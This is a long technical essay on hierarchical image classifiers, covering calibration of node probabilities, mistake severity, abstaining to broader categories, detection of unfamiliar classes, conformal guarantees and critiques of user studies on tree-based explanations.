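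Training does little to prevent this. Liu and Zhuang train only the nodes on the path to the true label, so a picture of a truck never trains their cat-or-dog node. The tree loss of Wan and colleagues also has no term for that node when the picture shows a truck. They combine it with a flat loss, which lowers the logits of both cat and dog and lowers the higher one more. But this effect nearly vanishes once the network gives both animals a low probability, so it doesn't train the node to output 50%. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Linderman and colleagues, 2022) adds a loss that trains such nodes to be uncertain.

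In a path such as "animal (55%), mammal (97%), cat (98%)", each percentage after the first is calculated on the condition that the earlier decisions were right. The high percentages for "mammal" and "cat" are therefore no evidence that "animal" was right, although it is easy to misread them that way. The path probability, 52%, is the product of all three percentages, so it includes the uncertainty of the first decision.

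### Whether the percentages can be taken literally

A percentage at a node is useful only if it is calibrated. Among the pictures for which a node gives a branch 80%, about 80% should belong to that branch, counting only pictures whose true category lies somewhere below the node. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

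Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, and the sum runs over all bins.

Small errors in the probabilities at the nodes can compound into a large error at the leaf, according to *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018), which covers trees of two-way decisions. If the model assigns the correct branch 95% at each of seven decisions when it should assign 90%, the path probability is 70% when it should be 48%.

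Errors can also cancel, so that a leaf looks calibrated when the nodes above it are not. Suppose that for a group of pictures, the root gives "animal" a probability of 80% and the node below it gives "cat" 60%, so the path probability of "cat" is 48%. If 60% of the pictures actually show animals and 80% of those animals are cats, then 48% of the pictures show cats. The path probability is correct for the group, but each decision on the path is off by 20 points.

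Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, prove that the error in any expected payoff splits exactly into one contribution per node. For a payoff of 1 when the picture shows a cat and 0 otherwise, the contributions in this example are:

- Root: (0.60 − 0.80) × 0.60 = −0.12
- Animal node: 0.60 × (0.80 − 0.60) = +0.12

In the first line, the final 0.60 is the predicted share of cats among animals. In the second line, the leading 0.60 is the true share of animals.

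Their measure takes the largest contribution instead of the sum, and their correction then changes the probabilities only at the faulty node. On synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities, a correction aimed at the sum reduced the total error but left errors at the nodes. The difference was much smaller on photographs of 30 species, where the node-level error fell from 0.125 to 0.034 with their method and to 0.036 with the ordinary one.

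Other results from 2026 differ on which level is better calibrated. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) reports an ECE of about 1% for broad categories of living things and 7 to 12% for narrow ones. Joy found the opposite for Jev on all three datasets. On CLINC150, Jev's ECE was 13.7% for broad categories and 2.0% for labels chosen directly. Laya's broad answers were better calibrated than its direct ones on two datasets and much worse on the third. Choosing a broad category is a separate task for these systems, and they can be worse at it.

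H²EDL roughly halves the flat classifier's expected calibration error (ECE), from 19.5% to 8.8% on aircraft and from 31.4% to 16.4% on skin lesions. Most of this gain seems to come from the evidence-based training, although Liu and Zhuang attribute it partly to splitting the label into smaller decisions. A flat classifier with evidence-based training had an ECE of 8.6% on aircraft. A tree with an ordinary softmax at each node did no better than the original flat classifier, with an ECE of 21.0% on aircraft and 31.7% on skin lesions.

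Entropy can fail to reveal errors even when a classifier is well calibrated. A classifier that gets 99% of its broad decisions right and is always 99.9% sure has an ECE of only 0.9%, yet it is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Liu and Zhuang do not claim that their method helps decide which predictions to trust, because it lowers overconfident probabilities without changing which predictions rank as more certain.

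### How serious a mistake is

The location of an error also gives a rough measure of its severity. Bertinetto and colleagues define severity as the height of the lowest node that has both the true and the predicted category below it. The paths to the two categories split at this node, so an error near the root counts as severe and an error just above the leaves counts as mild. They found that successive ImageNet classifiers made far fewer mistakes, but the proportions of mild and severe mistakes hardly changed.

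They tried to make the mistakes milder with a loss that gives less weight to decisions further from the root:

| Training | ImageNet subset: wrong labels | ImageNet subset: mean severity | iNaturalist: wrong labels | iNaturalist: mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 31.6% | 6.97 | 44.0% | 2.43 |
| Mild reweighting | 32.3% | 6.87 | 44.0% | 2.33 |
| Strong reweighting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 52.1% | 2.16 |

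Mild reweighting adds few wrong labels, but strong reweighting adds many while reducing mean severity. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) shows that mean severity can fall simply because a classifier adds mild mistakes to the severe ones it already makes, and that this largely explains the gains from strong reweighting. The paper's own method leaves the trained network unchanged and chooses the label with the lowest expected severity, which reduces severity only marginally.

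Averaging severity over all pictures, with correct labels counted as zero, avoids the illusion. By that measure, strong reweighting makes the ImageNet classifier worse, raising the average from 2.20 to 2.45. But *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) objects that this average mostly reflects how many mistakes a classifier makes, and recommends lowering the total severity without increasing the number of mistakes.

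The average severity per mistake and the average over all pictures still conflict in newer work. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compares two sets of text prompts for CLIP, with accuracies of 90.81% and 91.39%. The more accurate set has a higher average severity per mistake (2.51 against 2.45) but a lower average over all pictures (0.22 against 0.23). The paper also counts the mistakes at each level of severity, which is more informative. Its method made fewer severe mistakes than its competitors on four of five datasets, and slightly more on the fifth.

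When H²EDL misclassified an aircraft, it chose one from the right manufacturer more often than the flat classifier did. The two were statistically level in accuracy, so extra mild mistakes cannot explain the difference. This makes the result more convincing than a lower average severity alone. However, Liu and Zhuang compared severity only with the flat classifier, not with the ordinary softmax tree, so the improvement may not come from the tree.

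An error's height in the tree is also only a proxy for the harm it does. Liu and Zhuang contrast mistaking one kind of mole for another with calling a melanoma benign, and a tree organised by tissue type could place both errors at the same height. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) tests scores that add weights to the tree so that some errors can count more than others. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a classifier's probabilities don't measure how harmful a mistake would be.

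## Giving a coarser answer when the model is uncertain

For the blurred picture, the tree gave "animal" 95.8% and then "cat" only 55.0%, so the safest useful answer is "animal". A classifier can give such answers automatically by naming a leaf when it is confident enough and otherwise stopping higher on the path, for example at "bird" when the species is unclear.

A broader answer is more likely to be right, since every cat is an animal, but it carries less information. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels everything "object" is always correct but uninformative. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, treated this trade-off as an optimisation problem in which the classifier gives the most informative answers it can while keeping its error rate below a fixed limit.

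The information in an answer depends on how many categories it rules out. With four equally likely categories, "cat" carries two bits, "animal" one, and the root none. Their algorithm, DARTS, weighs information against accuracy with a multiplier λ. If node v has probability p(v) and information r(v), the algorithm chooses the node with the highest value of

p(v) · (r(v) + λ)

When λ is 0, "cat" scores 0.527 × 2 = 1.05 for the blurred picture and "animal" scores 0.958 × 1 = 0.96, so the answer is "cat". When λ is 1, "cat" scores 1.58 and "animal" scores 1.92, so the answer is "animal". When λ is above about 23, the answer is the root. The algorithm searches for the λ that meets the accuracy target.

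Deng and colleagues proved that this search reaches an optimal solution under practical conditions and tested it on datasets with 65 to more than 10,000 categories. In his thesis of the same year, Deng reported 90% accuracy on 10,000 categories, with informative answers 83% of the time.

### Where to stop on the path

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to a hierarchical classifier with a ResNet50 backbone and a separate softmax at each inner node. Their classifier finds the leaf with the highest path probability, as in soft inference. It then follows the path from the root toward that leaf and stops before the first node that does not meet its threshold.

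They tried two kinds of threshold. A path threshold sets one minimum for the path probability, which can only fall as the path gets longer. Node thresholds set a separate minimum for each decision. The two pictures with similar final confidence from the previous section show the difference:

| | First decision | Second decision | Third decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A, branch probability | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
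| Picture A, path probability so far | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Picture B, branch probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Picture B, path probability so far | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

With a path threshold of 0.75, picture A gets the answer from the second decision and picture B gets the answer from the first. If every node has a threshold of 0.75 instead, picture A gets the same answer, but picture B passes all three decisions and gets a leaf with only a 51% chance of being right. Node thresholds catch a single doubtful decision but can miss doubt that builds up along the path.

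Either rule fails if a node is confident about pictures that don't belong below it, like the cat-or-dog node that gave "cat" 95% for a truck. Chen and colleagues therefore trained with a loss in two parts:

L = α · L_path + β · L_off-path

The first part is a cross-entropy loss for the true path, with more weight on nodes that have more of the tree below them. The second part covers every node off the true path. It is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the node's output, so it is smallest when the node divides its probability evenly. For the truck, the cat-or-dog node has a loss of 1.55, which would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the node gave each animal 50%. The training pictures of trucks serve as unfamiliar examples for the animal nodes, so no extra pictures are necessary.

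### Results on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Chen and colleagues removed whole branches of the WordNet tree before training so that pictures from those branches would be unfamiliar to the networks. The correct answer for a removed category is its nearest ancestor that remains in the tree, so the correct answer for a junco, a small songbird absent from training, is "bird". They trained every network from scratch because the available pretrained networks had already been trained on the removed categories.

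On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, a path threshold gave 73% accuracy on unfamiliar pictures and 74% on familiar ones. A classifier that always names a leaf would score zero on the unfamiliar pictures. However, 15 of the 17 removed categories came from branches near the top of the tree, so most of the correct answers for unfamiliar pictures were very broad. The result therefore gives little evidence of whether the method can recognise a new bird species as a bird.

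If "robin" is a leaf in the tree, answering "bird" for a robin counts as wrong when measuring accuracy on familiar pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured hierarchy distance, the number of edges in the tree between the answer and the truth. Answering "bird" for a robin gives a distance of one, and naming another species directly below "bird" gives a distance of two.

With node thresholds, accuracy on familiar pictures fell from 82.75% to 74.46%, but the average distance barely changed, from 0.4045 to 0.4005. Stopping early can't correct a wrong leaf, so the 8.29-point drop means that about one picture in twelve lost a correct leaf and got a broader answer instead. Those pictures added at least 0.083 to the average distance, while early stops on pictures with a wrong leaf reduced it by slightly more. By this measure, the rule made almost no overall difference on familiar pictures.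 On unfamiliar pictures, the distance fell steadily as the thresholds became stricter.

The flat classifier in this comparison could only name a leaf or reject the picture, so it could not answer "bird". Chen and colleagues did not test a flat classifier that adds up the probabilities of all the bird species. That test would have shown whether the intermediate decisions were necessary.

### Detecting that something is unfamiliar

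Chen and colleagues also tested whether the path can reveal that a picture is unfamiliar. They compared three scores: the path probability of the predicted leaf, the mean entropy of the nodes on its path, and the minimum entropy of those nodes. Picture A, with entropies of 0.24, 0.19 and 1.00 bits, has a mean of 0.48 and a minimum of 0.19, while both are 0.72 for picture B.

They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect score gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%. In the table, "fine" refers to categories removed from low in the tree, which resemble the remaining ones, and "coarse" refers to whole branches removed near the top. The path scores come from networks trained with the off-path loss.

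| Score | ImageNet-100, fine | ImageNet-100, all | ImageNet-1K, fine | ImageNet-1K, coarse | ImageNet-1K, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat classifier, highest probability | 72.47% | 90.25% | 74.30% | 80.42% | 77.96% |
| Path probability | 79.40% | 92.29% | 72.62% | 82.00% | 77.73% |
| Mean path entropy | 79.40% | 94.08% | 63.65% | 84.23% | 74.21% |
| Minimum path entropy | 76.81% | 94.38% | 60.64% | 69.60% | 62.04% |

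Minimum path entropy performed best on ImageNet-100 but by far the worst on ImageNet-1K, which uses the full thousand categories. Without the off-path loss, it reached 58.64% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 77.96% for the flat classifier. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was the training weights, which were extremely small for some branches of the larger tree.

The score's definition is also a likely cause. A single confident decision makes the minimum low, however uncertain the rest of the path is. An unknown bird should produce such a path, with confident decisions down to "bird" and an uncertain choice of species. The ImageNet-1K tree has up to 15 levels, versus six for ImageNet-100, so its paths have more chances to include an easy decision. The mean has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the confident decisions dilute the uncertain one. This fits the mean's results on ImageNet-1K,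 where it beat the flat classifier on coarse categories but trailed it by more than ten points on fine ones.

The off-path loss did not help consistently either. With the ImageNet-1K network and minimum path entropy, it lowered the AUROC from 88.22% to 78.21% on SUN photographs of scenes and from 80.04% to 72.39% on iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals.

The choice of tree made little difference on ImageNet-100. A tree induced from a flat network's weights gave 81.28% accuracy on familiar pictures and an AUROC of 93.15% with minimum path entropy. A pruned WordNet tree gave 82.38% and 93.70%. Chen and colleagues saw no apparent benefit from the induced tree. An NBDT had lost accuracy with the WordNet tree, but it sets each node's weights by averaging the category weights, whereas Chen and colleagues' model learns the weights for each node. The tradeoff between accuracy and groups with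 familiar names may therefore be specific to the NBDT.

When the classifier gave a wrong answer for an unfamiliar picture, it usually followed the right path but went too far. Given a junco, for example, it would go past "bird" and name a species from its training data. When it was wrong about a familiar picture, it tended to stop one node too early. Stricter thresholds make answers that are too specific less common, but make answers that are too general more common.

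### Adding an "other" branch

The tendency to go too far looks much worse in later tests. In *ProHOC*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) ran Chen and colleagues' code on three larger or more finely divided datasets. The method's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures was only 7.8%, 8.4% and 14.4%, even though they chose the thresholds using the test pictures, which gives the method an unfair advantage.

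Several differences could explain the gap between these figures and the earlier 73%. Wallin and colleagues weighted each correct node equally, however many pictures it had, and chose thresholds to minimise hierarchy distance rather than maximise accuracy. The categories they removed also came from many depths of the tree. No experiment separates these possible causes, but the 73% does not hold for harder cases.

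Their own method adds a branch called "other" to every inner node, so that "other bird" competes directly with the known species. Training includes no unfamiliar pictures, so the method estimates the probability of "other" from the network's uncertainty. It adds the entropy among the known branches to the probability that the network gives to categories outside the node, then rescales the values for all branches to sum to one.

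Suppose the network gives two known bird species 40% each and everything else 20%. Using only the outside probability would give "other bird" 20%, so the network would choose a known species. Adding the entropy between the two equal branches, which is 0.69 in natural units, raises the score for "other bird" to 0.89. After rescaling, "other bird" gets 53% and each species gets 24%.

The final answer is the node with the lowest expected hierarchy distance. This method requires no thresholds, but it does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

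Wallin and colleagues also trained a separate network for each level of the tree, from the broadest groups down to the leaves. They expected the upper networks to rely on features that all cats share, and the leaf network to rely on the markings of particular breeds. An upper network should then classify an unknown breed as a cat, even though the leaf network can't match it to any breed it was trained on.

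In the table, each cell gives accuracy on familiar pictures followed by accuracy on unfamiliar ones:

| Dataset | Always name a leaf | Thresholds at each node | "Other" branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganised ImageNet subset | 79.7% / 0% | 76.8% / 7.8% | 62.5% / 30.3% |
| iNaturalist19 (species) | 72.4% / 0% | 68.1% / 8.4% | 57.7% / 35.6% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 84.7% / 0% | 77.9% / 14.4% | 78.0% / 22.7% |

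The new method gives the right broad answer much more often, but on the first two datasets it loses about 15 to 17 points on familiar pictures, and it still places at most about a third of the unfamiliar ones correctly. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the depth. When Wallin and colleagues gave their networks the correct depth for each picture, accuracy on unfamiliar pictures rose to between 67.6% and 75.9%.

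The separate networks also allow a direct test of whether learning broad categories separately helps. Wallin and colleagues compared each upper network with the leaf network, adding up the leaf network's probabilities within each broad category. On unfamiliar pictures, the upper networks were more accurate by 1.6 points on the ImageNet subset, 2.9 on species and 17.0 on aircraft. This is some of the best evidence for intermediate decisions, because the broad decision comes from a network of its own. However, the method needs a separate network for each level of the tree, which means 11 networks for ImageNet.

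### Flat classifiers can also give broad answers

One classifier can be more accurate than another simply because it gives broader answers, so a fair test must compare them at equal specificity. Valmadre did this by varying the threshold and tracing how correctness changes as answers become more specific. On familiar categories, the flat softmax with summed probabilities beat the classifiers that work down from the root at every level of specificity. As mentioned earlier, separate decisions do relatively well on unseen categories, which agrees with the later results of Wallin and colleagues.

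Using the hierarchy in training still helped. Valmadre based a loss on the structured hinge loss, which penalizes the network unless it scores the right answer above wrong ones by a margin. Training with Valmadre's loss clearly beat the flat baseline.

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) bases its method entirely on flat classifiers. The method first recalibrates the leaf probabilities, then adds them up to get a probability for each inner node. Its rule, Climbing, starts at the most likely leaf and moves up until a node's probability reaches the threshold. In one example, the network's top answer, "golden retriever", has a probability of 29% and is wrong. Any threshold above 29% moves the answer up to a broader, correct category.

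An alternative rule chooses the most specific node anywhere in the tree that reaches the threshold. Suppose a model shown a picture of a cat assigns 40% to cat, 5% to dog, 30% to car and 25% to truck. At a threshold of 40%, both rules answer "cat". At 50%, the alternative answers "vehicle", which has 55%, so raising the threshold has made a correct answer wrong. Climbing moves up past "animal", which has 45%, and stops at the root, which is correct but uninformative. Goren and colleagues point out that raising the threshold can never make a correct answer from Climbing incorrect.

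Coverage measures how specific an answer is. It equals one minus log(number of categories below the node) divided by log(total number of categories), so a leaf has a coverage of 1 and the root 0. With a thousand categories, a node containing ten has a coverage of 0.67. One large network made errors on 13% of ImageNet pictures when it always named a leaf. A threshold of 0.77 reduced the errors to 4%, with an average coverage of 0.80.

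Across 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, the Climbing rule reduced the area under the error-coverage curve by an average of 15% compared with rejecting uncertain pictures outright, while the alternative rule reduced it by 7%. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of rule. Networks that started from CLIP, with a final layer trained on ImageNet, sometimes improved on comparable ordinary networks by 40% or more.

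Broad answers are thus useful even when the probability of "bird" is only a sum over species.

### What the methods guarantee

Someone who relies on these answers may want to set the error rate in advance. Goren and colleagues do this with a calibration set, labelled pictures that the network did not train on. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each of the n calibration pictures, find the lowest threshold at which the answer becomes correct.
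2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. For a target accuracy of 1 − α, use the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 5,000 pictures and a target of 95%, this is the 4,751st threshold. They prove that accuracy on new pictures then falls within a margin ε of the target, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration pictures. For these numbers and δ = 0.1, the margin is about half a percentage point.

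In their tests at this target, their method's average accuracy missed the target by 0.02 points, compared with 0.69 for DARTS. Coverage was similar, at 0.76 for their method and 0.74 for DARTS, but at a target of 99% it was 0.40 and 0.22. The method overshoots low targets because giving broader answers cannot make a classifier less accurate. If a network already names the right leaf 80% of the time, no threshold will lower its accuracy to 70%.

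Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee by returning a set of categories that contains the true one with a chosen probability, regardless of how good the network is. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) requires the set to match either a single node of the tree or a combination of up to three nodes. When the set matches a single node, that node is a broad answer, which is correct exactly when the set contains the true category.

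A poor network meets the guarantee by giving very broad answers. The table shows the average number of categories in a set at 90% confidence:

| Dataset | Any set of categories | One node | Up to three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 categories) | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Caltech-256 (256 categories) | 1.9 | 44.7 | 20.3 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (1,000 species) | 25.5 | 520.9 | 389.7 |

On the plants, where the network identifies the right species only 42% of the time, the average single-node answer covers more than half of all the species. For a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, the single node was the root, which covers every species. When the answer could include up to three nodes, it was three species, including the right one. The network was uncertain between plants that look alike but are far apart in the botanical tree, so their only shared ancestor was near the top. Stopping on the path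 works poorly whenever the tree separates classes that the network confuses.

Mortier and colleagues also add a random number to the stopping rule, because moving up one node can add far more probability than the target requires. Without the random number, the single-node method returned all ten categories for every CIFAR10 picture. But the randomness means the same picture can get a narrower answer on one run and a broader one on the next, which is a problem for anyone who reads the stopping point as an explanation.

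den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, allow any mixture of leaves and broader nodes. Among the candidate sets, their method chooses the one with the lowest value of

number of nodes + β × number of categories they cover

The method keeps its guarantee valid despite this choice by using a threshold strict enough for all the candidates at once. On ImageNet, with a target of 98%, an ordinary conformal set listed 11 categories on average, while the hierarchical set listed 3.7 nodes covering 86 categories. The hierarchical set scores better at the researchers' setting of β = 0.04, but on these averages the ordinary set would score better if β were above about 0.1. Which set is better therefore depends on how strongly someone prefers short answers, and people may differ on that. In a small comparison, den Hengst and colleagues preferred their own method's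 sets for 71% of ImageNet pictures. They were the only judges and could recognise their method by its shorter answers, so this is very weak evidence about other users.

The conformal guarantees are averages over all pictures. If four in five pictures show mammals and the rest show birds, a classifier could meet a 95% target by being right for 99% of the mammals and 79% of the birds. A user with a picture of a bird would then get a wrong answer 21% of the time, though the target allows only 5% on average.

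The guarantees of Goren, Mortier and den Hengst also hold only if new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. They do not cover a species that first appears after calibration, although this is when a user would most want the classifier to answer "bird". Chen, Wallin and their colleagues designed their methods for that case, but can report only how often the methods worked on the categories they held out.

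## Surveys in which people preferred stepwise explanations

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys to test whether a path of decisions helps people judge a model's label. They ran them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The surveys used pictures from CIFAR10 and two models, an NBDT with a ResNet18 backbone and a flat ResNet18 explained by saliency maps.

| Task | What people saw | Result |
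|---|---|---|
| Find the one wrong prediction among three pictures | Either the tree's decisions or saliency maps | 237 of 600 right with the tree, 87 of 600 with saliency maps |
| Name the object in a blurred picture | Both models' labels, with an explanation of each | 312 of 600 answers matched the tree, 167 matched the flat network |
| Choose which model to trust | Both explanations of the same label | 65.9% of the 374 people who chose a model chose the tree |

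### Finding the wrong prediction

In the first task, the model had classified two of the three pictures correctly, and people had to find the one it had misclassified. One group saw the tree's decisions and their probabilities, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)", but not the final decision. The other group saw saliency maps and class probabilities. Wan and colleagues concluded that people recognise mistakes nearly three times better with the tree.

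If people had to choose one of the three pictures, guessing would give a score of 33.3%, and the tree group scored 39.5%. Guessing would produce a score that high only about once in a thousand surveys, assuming the 600 answers were independent. The tree therefore probably helped, but the group's score was only about 6 percentage points above guessing.

The ratio is threefold mostly because the saliency group scored only 14.5%. Wan and colleagues call the task nearly impossible with saliency maps, because a map usually highlights the main object whether or not the label is right. That would explain a score near chance, which is 33%, but not one so far below it. People must have relied on something that led them to the wrong picture, such as a tidy map or a high probability.

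People may also have been allowed to decline to choose, which the published description does not rule out. If 339 people had declined and the other 261 had guessed, 87 would have been right. The ratio would then partly measure how willing each group was to answer.

Hiding the label also favoured the tree, because people could check "animal, mammal" against the picture, while a saliency map gave them no category to check. In ordinary use, people also see the label, and can tell without an explanation that "truck" is wrong for a clear photograph of a cat.

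The tree group failed to spot the wrong prediction 363 times. Wan and colleagues point out that people did not see the final decision, so they could not have detected errors there. Those errors make up about 37% of the tree's total. At that rate, they would account for 222 of the 600 questions, so at least 141 of the misses would have happened when the displayed path had already taken a wrong branch.

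If people guessed on those 222 questions, they would have got 74 right. That would leave 163 right answers among the other 378 questions, a success rate of 43%. So people probably missed the error more often than they found it, even when the displayed path contained it. One reason may be that some names overlap, such as "placental" and "vertebrate".

### Following a model on blurred pictures

For the next survey, Wan and colleagues reduced the pictures' resolution by a factor of four so that people would have to rely on the models. If the factor applies to each side, a CIFAR10 picture shrinks to 8 by 8 pixels. Without help, people named the object correctly in 163 of 600 answers, or 27.2%. The researchers describe this as not much better than guessing, although guessing among ten categories would be right only 10% of the time.

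Other questions added two suggested labels, one from the flat network with a saliency map and one from the tree with its decisions, such as "animal, mammal, cat". The two labels always differed. The tree was right for 30% of the pictures, the flat network for another 30%, and neither for 40%. With these suggestions, people got 255 of 600 answers right, or 42.5%.

People followed the tree in 312 answers and the flat network in 167, and they rejected both in 119. These add up to 598 of the 600 answers, and the paper does not account for the other two. The two models were right equally often, so higher accuracy does not explain the preference for the tree. Wan and colleagues interpreted the result as improved trust but did not report separate figures for the tree's right and wrong predictions.

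The published totals leave a wide range of possibilities. If each picture received the same number of answers, the tree was right in 180 cases and wrong in 420. Both rows of this table are consistent with every reported total:

| Possible behaviour | Followed the tree when it was right | Followed the tree when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least discerning | 74 of 180 (41%) | 238 of 420 (57%) |
| Most discerning | 180 of 180 (100%) | 132 of 420 (31%) |

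In the first row, people follow the tree more often when it is wrong than when it is right, so its explanations mislead them. In the second, they accept every correct label and reject most of the wrong ones. Calculating the same two percentages from the actual answers would show whether people's trust was warranted, and calculating them for the flat network would show whether the tree did better.

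The rise in accuracy shows that people used some judgement, since always following one model or choosing between the two labels at random would have given 30%. But they may have based that judgement on the picture rather than the explanations. A blurred shape that could be any of ten things is easier to identify when the only suggestions are "cat" and "ship". A group that saw both labels without explanations would have shown how much the labels alone helped.

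In 240 cases both models were wrong, so people could be right only by rejecting both labels. People rejected both labels only 119 times in the whole survey, and two answers were missing, so they accepted a wrong label in at least 119 of the 240 cases.

A path can also seem more convincing than it should. Suppose someone can make out an animal in the blurred picture but not which one, and the tree outputs "animal, mammal, cat" while the flat network outputs "dog". The tree's answer seems partly confirmed because its first word matches what the person sees. "Dog" also implies an animal and a mammal, but the flat network shows only the final label. Recognising an animal gives no reason to prefer "cat" to "dog", although the display may make it feel like one.

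### Choosing a model to trust

The remaining survey asked people which of two "experts", if either, they trusted based on their explanations. One explanation was the tree's path, and the other was a saliency map made with the widely used method Grad-CAM. Wan and colleagues used only pictures to which both models gave the same label, so people could not prefer one model for its answer. This makes the comparison of explanations cleaner than in the blurred-picture survey.

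Of the 374 people who chose one of the models, 65.9% chose the tree. For misclassified pictures, 73.5% chose it, so the share for correctly classified pictures must have been below 65.9%. Wan and colleagues present the 73.5% as further support for the tree.

The tree's advantage over the saliency map grew on these pictures, which is better read as a warning. Both models had given the pictures the same wrong label, so people had no good reason to trust either one. An explanation that helps people judge a prediction should become less convincing when the prediction is wrong. The larger advantage is what we would expect if a series of plausible names made a wrong label easier to believe.

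Other explanations are more favourable. Some people may have chosen the tree because it showed a doubtful decision, which they valued as a warning. Others may have rejected the flat network because they noticed a saliency map highlighting the wrong part of the picture, in which case the map rather than the tree would have exposed the error.

The share of people who chose "neither" would help decide between these readings, but the published percentages exclude those people. If the survey collected 600 answers, as the other two did, then 226 people trusted neither model and only about 41% chose the tree. If people chose "neither" more often on misclassified pictures, that would suggest that the explanations helped them recognise errors. If they chose it equally or less often, the 73.5% would look much more like misplaced trust.

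### The missing comparisons

All three surveys compare a tree with a saliency map, but the two differ in more than the use of intermediate decisions. The tree's explanation is in words, while the map is a coloured overlay that takes some practice to read. People may have preferred the tree because they found words easier to understand.

Comparing the tree with a short list of the flat network's most probable categories would have tested this. Such a list also uses words, and it would show, for example, that cat and dog were the two most probable categories. If people did as well with the list as with the tree, the benefit would come from seeing named alternatives, and nobody would need to retrain the network.

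Showing people a tree with shuffled inner-node names would test whether they respond to the content of the path or only to its form. The format would stay the same, but a path to "cat" might begin with "vehicle". People who read the steps should trust this version much less.

A harder test would keep the names in place and swap the percentages between pictures. The tree fixes the names above the label "cat", so only the percentages add information about a particular prediction beyond its label. If people gave the same answers after the swap, they would not be using the path to judge uncertainty.

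Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose survey questions Wan and colleagues adapted, controlled the comparison more tightly. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight and whether people could see its formula, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

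In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see a simple formula did not follow the model's good predictions significantly more closely than people who could not. The model priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high, and people corrected these errors less when they could see the formula. In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual. The researchers suggest that the extra information had kept people from noticing the odd features. A path of decisions could have a similar effect if people read the names of the decisions instead of looking closely at the picture.

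A further difficulty is that following a model may be reasonable given what a person already believes. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* takes these prior beliefs into account when comparing decisions made with a black-box model and with interpretable ones, and measures how far people's reliance exceeds what the information justifies. It finds that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, and that the amount varies between models that would usually count as equally interpretable.

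### Building a hierarchy from parts of the input

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) also reports that people trust a hierarchical explanation more. Its method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), builds the hierarchy by grouping words in a sentence or patches in a picture, rather than from intermediate decisions such as "animal" before "cat". ACD works on an existing network without retraining, so the explanation concerns the original network.

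ACD needs a score for how much a group of words or patches contributes to the prediction. It gets this by splitting the output of every layer into two parts, β for the group and γ for everything else, which always add up to the layer's actual output. When a layer multiplies its input by weights, the method multiplies each part separately and divides any added constant between them. Many layers also replace negative numbers with zero. The method splits that operation as follows:

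β′ = max(0, β)  and  γ′ = max(0, β + γ) − max(0, β)

Suppose that in one unit of a network, "very good" contributes 3 and "not" contributes −5. The total is −2, so the unit outputs 0. The formulas assign 3 to "very good" and −3 to the rest of the phrase. These values show that "very good" was positive by itself and that "not" cancelled it, which you can't tell from the unit's output of 0. At the last layer, β is the group's contribution to the logit.

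The hierarchy grows from these scores:

1. Score each word or patch by itself.
2. Add the highest-scoring groups to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or patch, and rank the larger groups by how much the extension raised the score.
4. Repeat until the groups cover the whole sentence. For pictures, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge the groups that remain.

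For "not very good", the user sees that the network scores "very good" as strongly positive and the full phrase as negative. The hierarchy can also show where an error occurs. In one film review, the network correctly scored praise for the cast as positive and a complaint that the film was ordinary as negative, but it scored the two phrases together as positive and so mislabelled the review. In a picture of an ice hockey player, the network distinguished "puck" from other likely labels only after the patch with the puck merged with a patch showing the player's skates. Singh and colleagues infer that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence of a puck.

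### What eleven students preferred

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students at their own university who had all taken a machine learning class. They compared it with three methods that do not build a hierarchy. One of these, contextual decomposition (CD), uses the same kind of score as ACD, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of the hierarchy. The tests covered film reviews, handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

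In one task, students had to identify the more accurate of two networks from their explanations. The weaker network was a copy of the stronger one with some of its weights shuffled, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. Each question included one example that only the first network got right and one that only the second got right, so students could not choose by counting correct answers. This task is a better test than asking about trust because it has a right answer.

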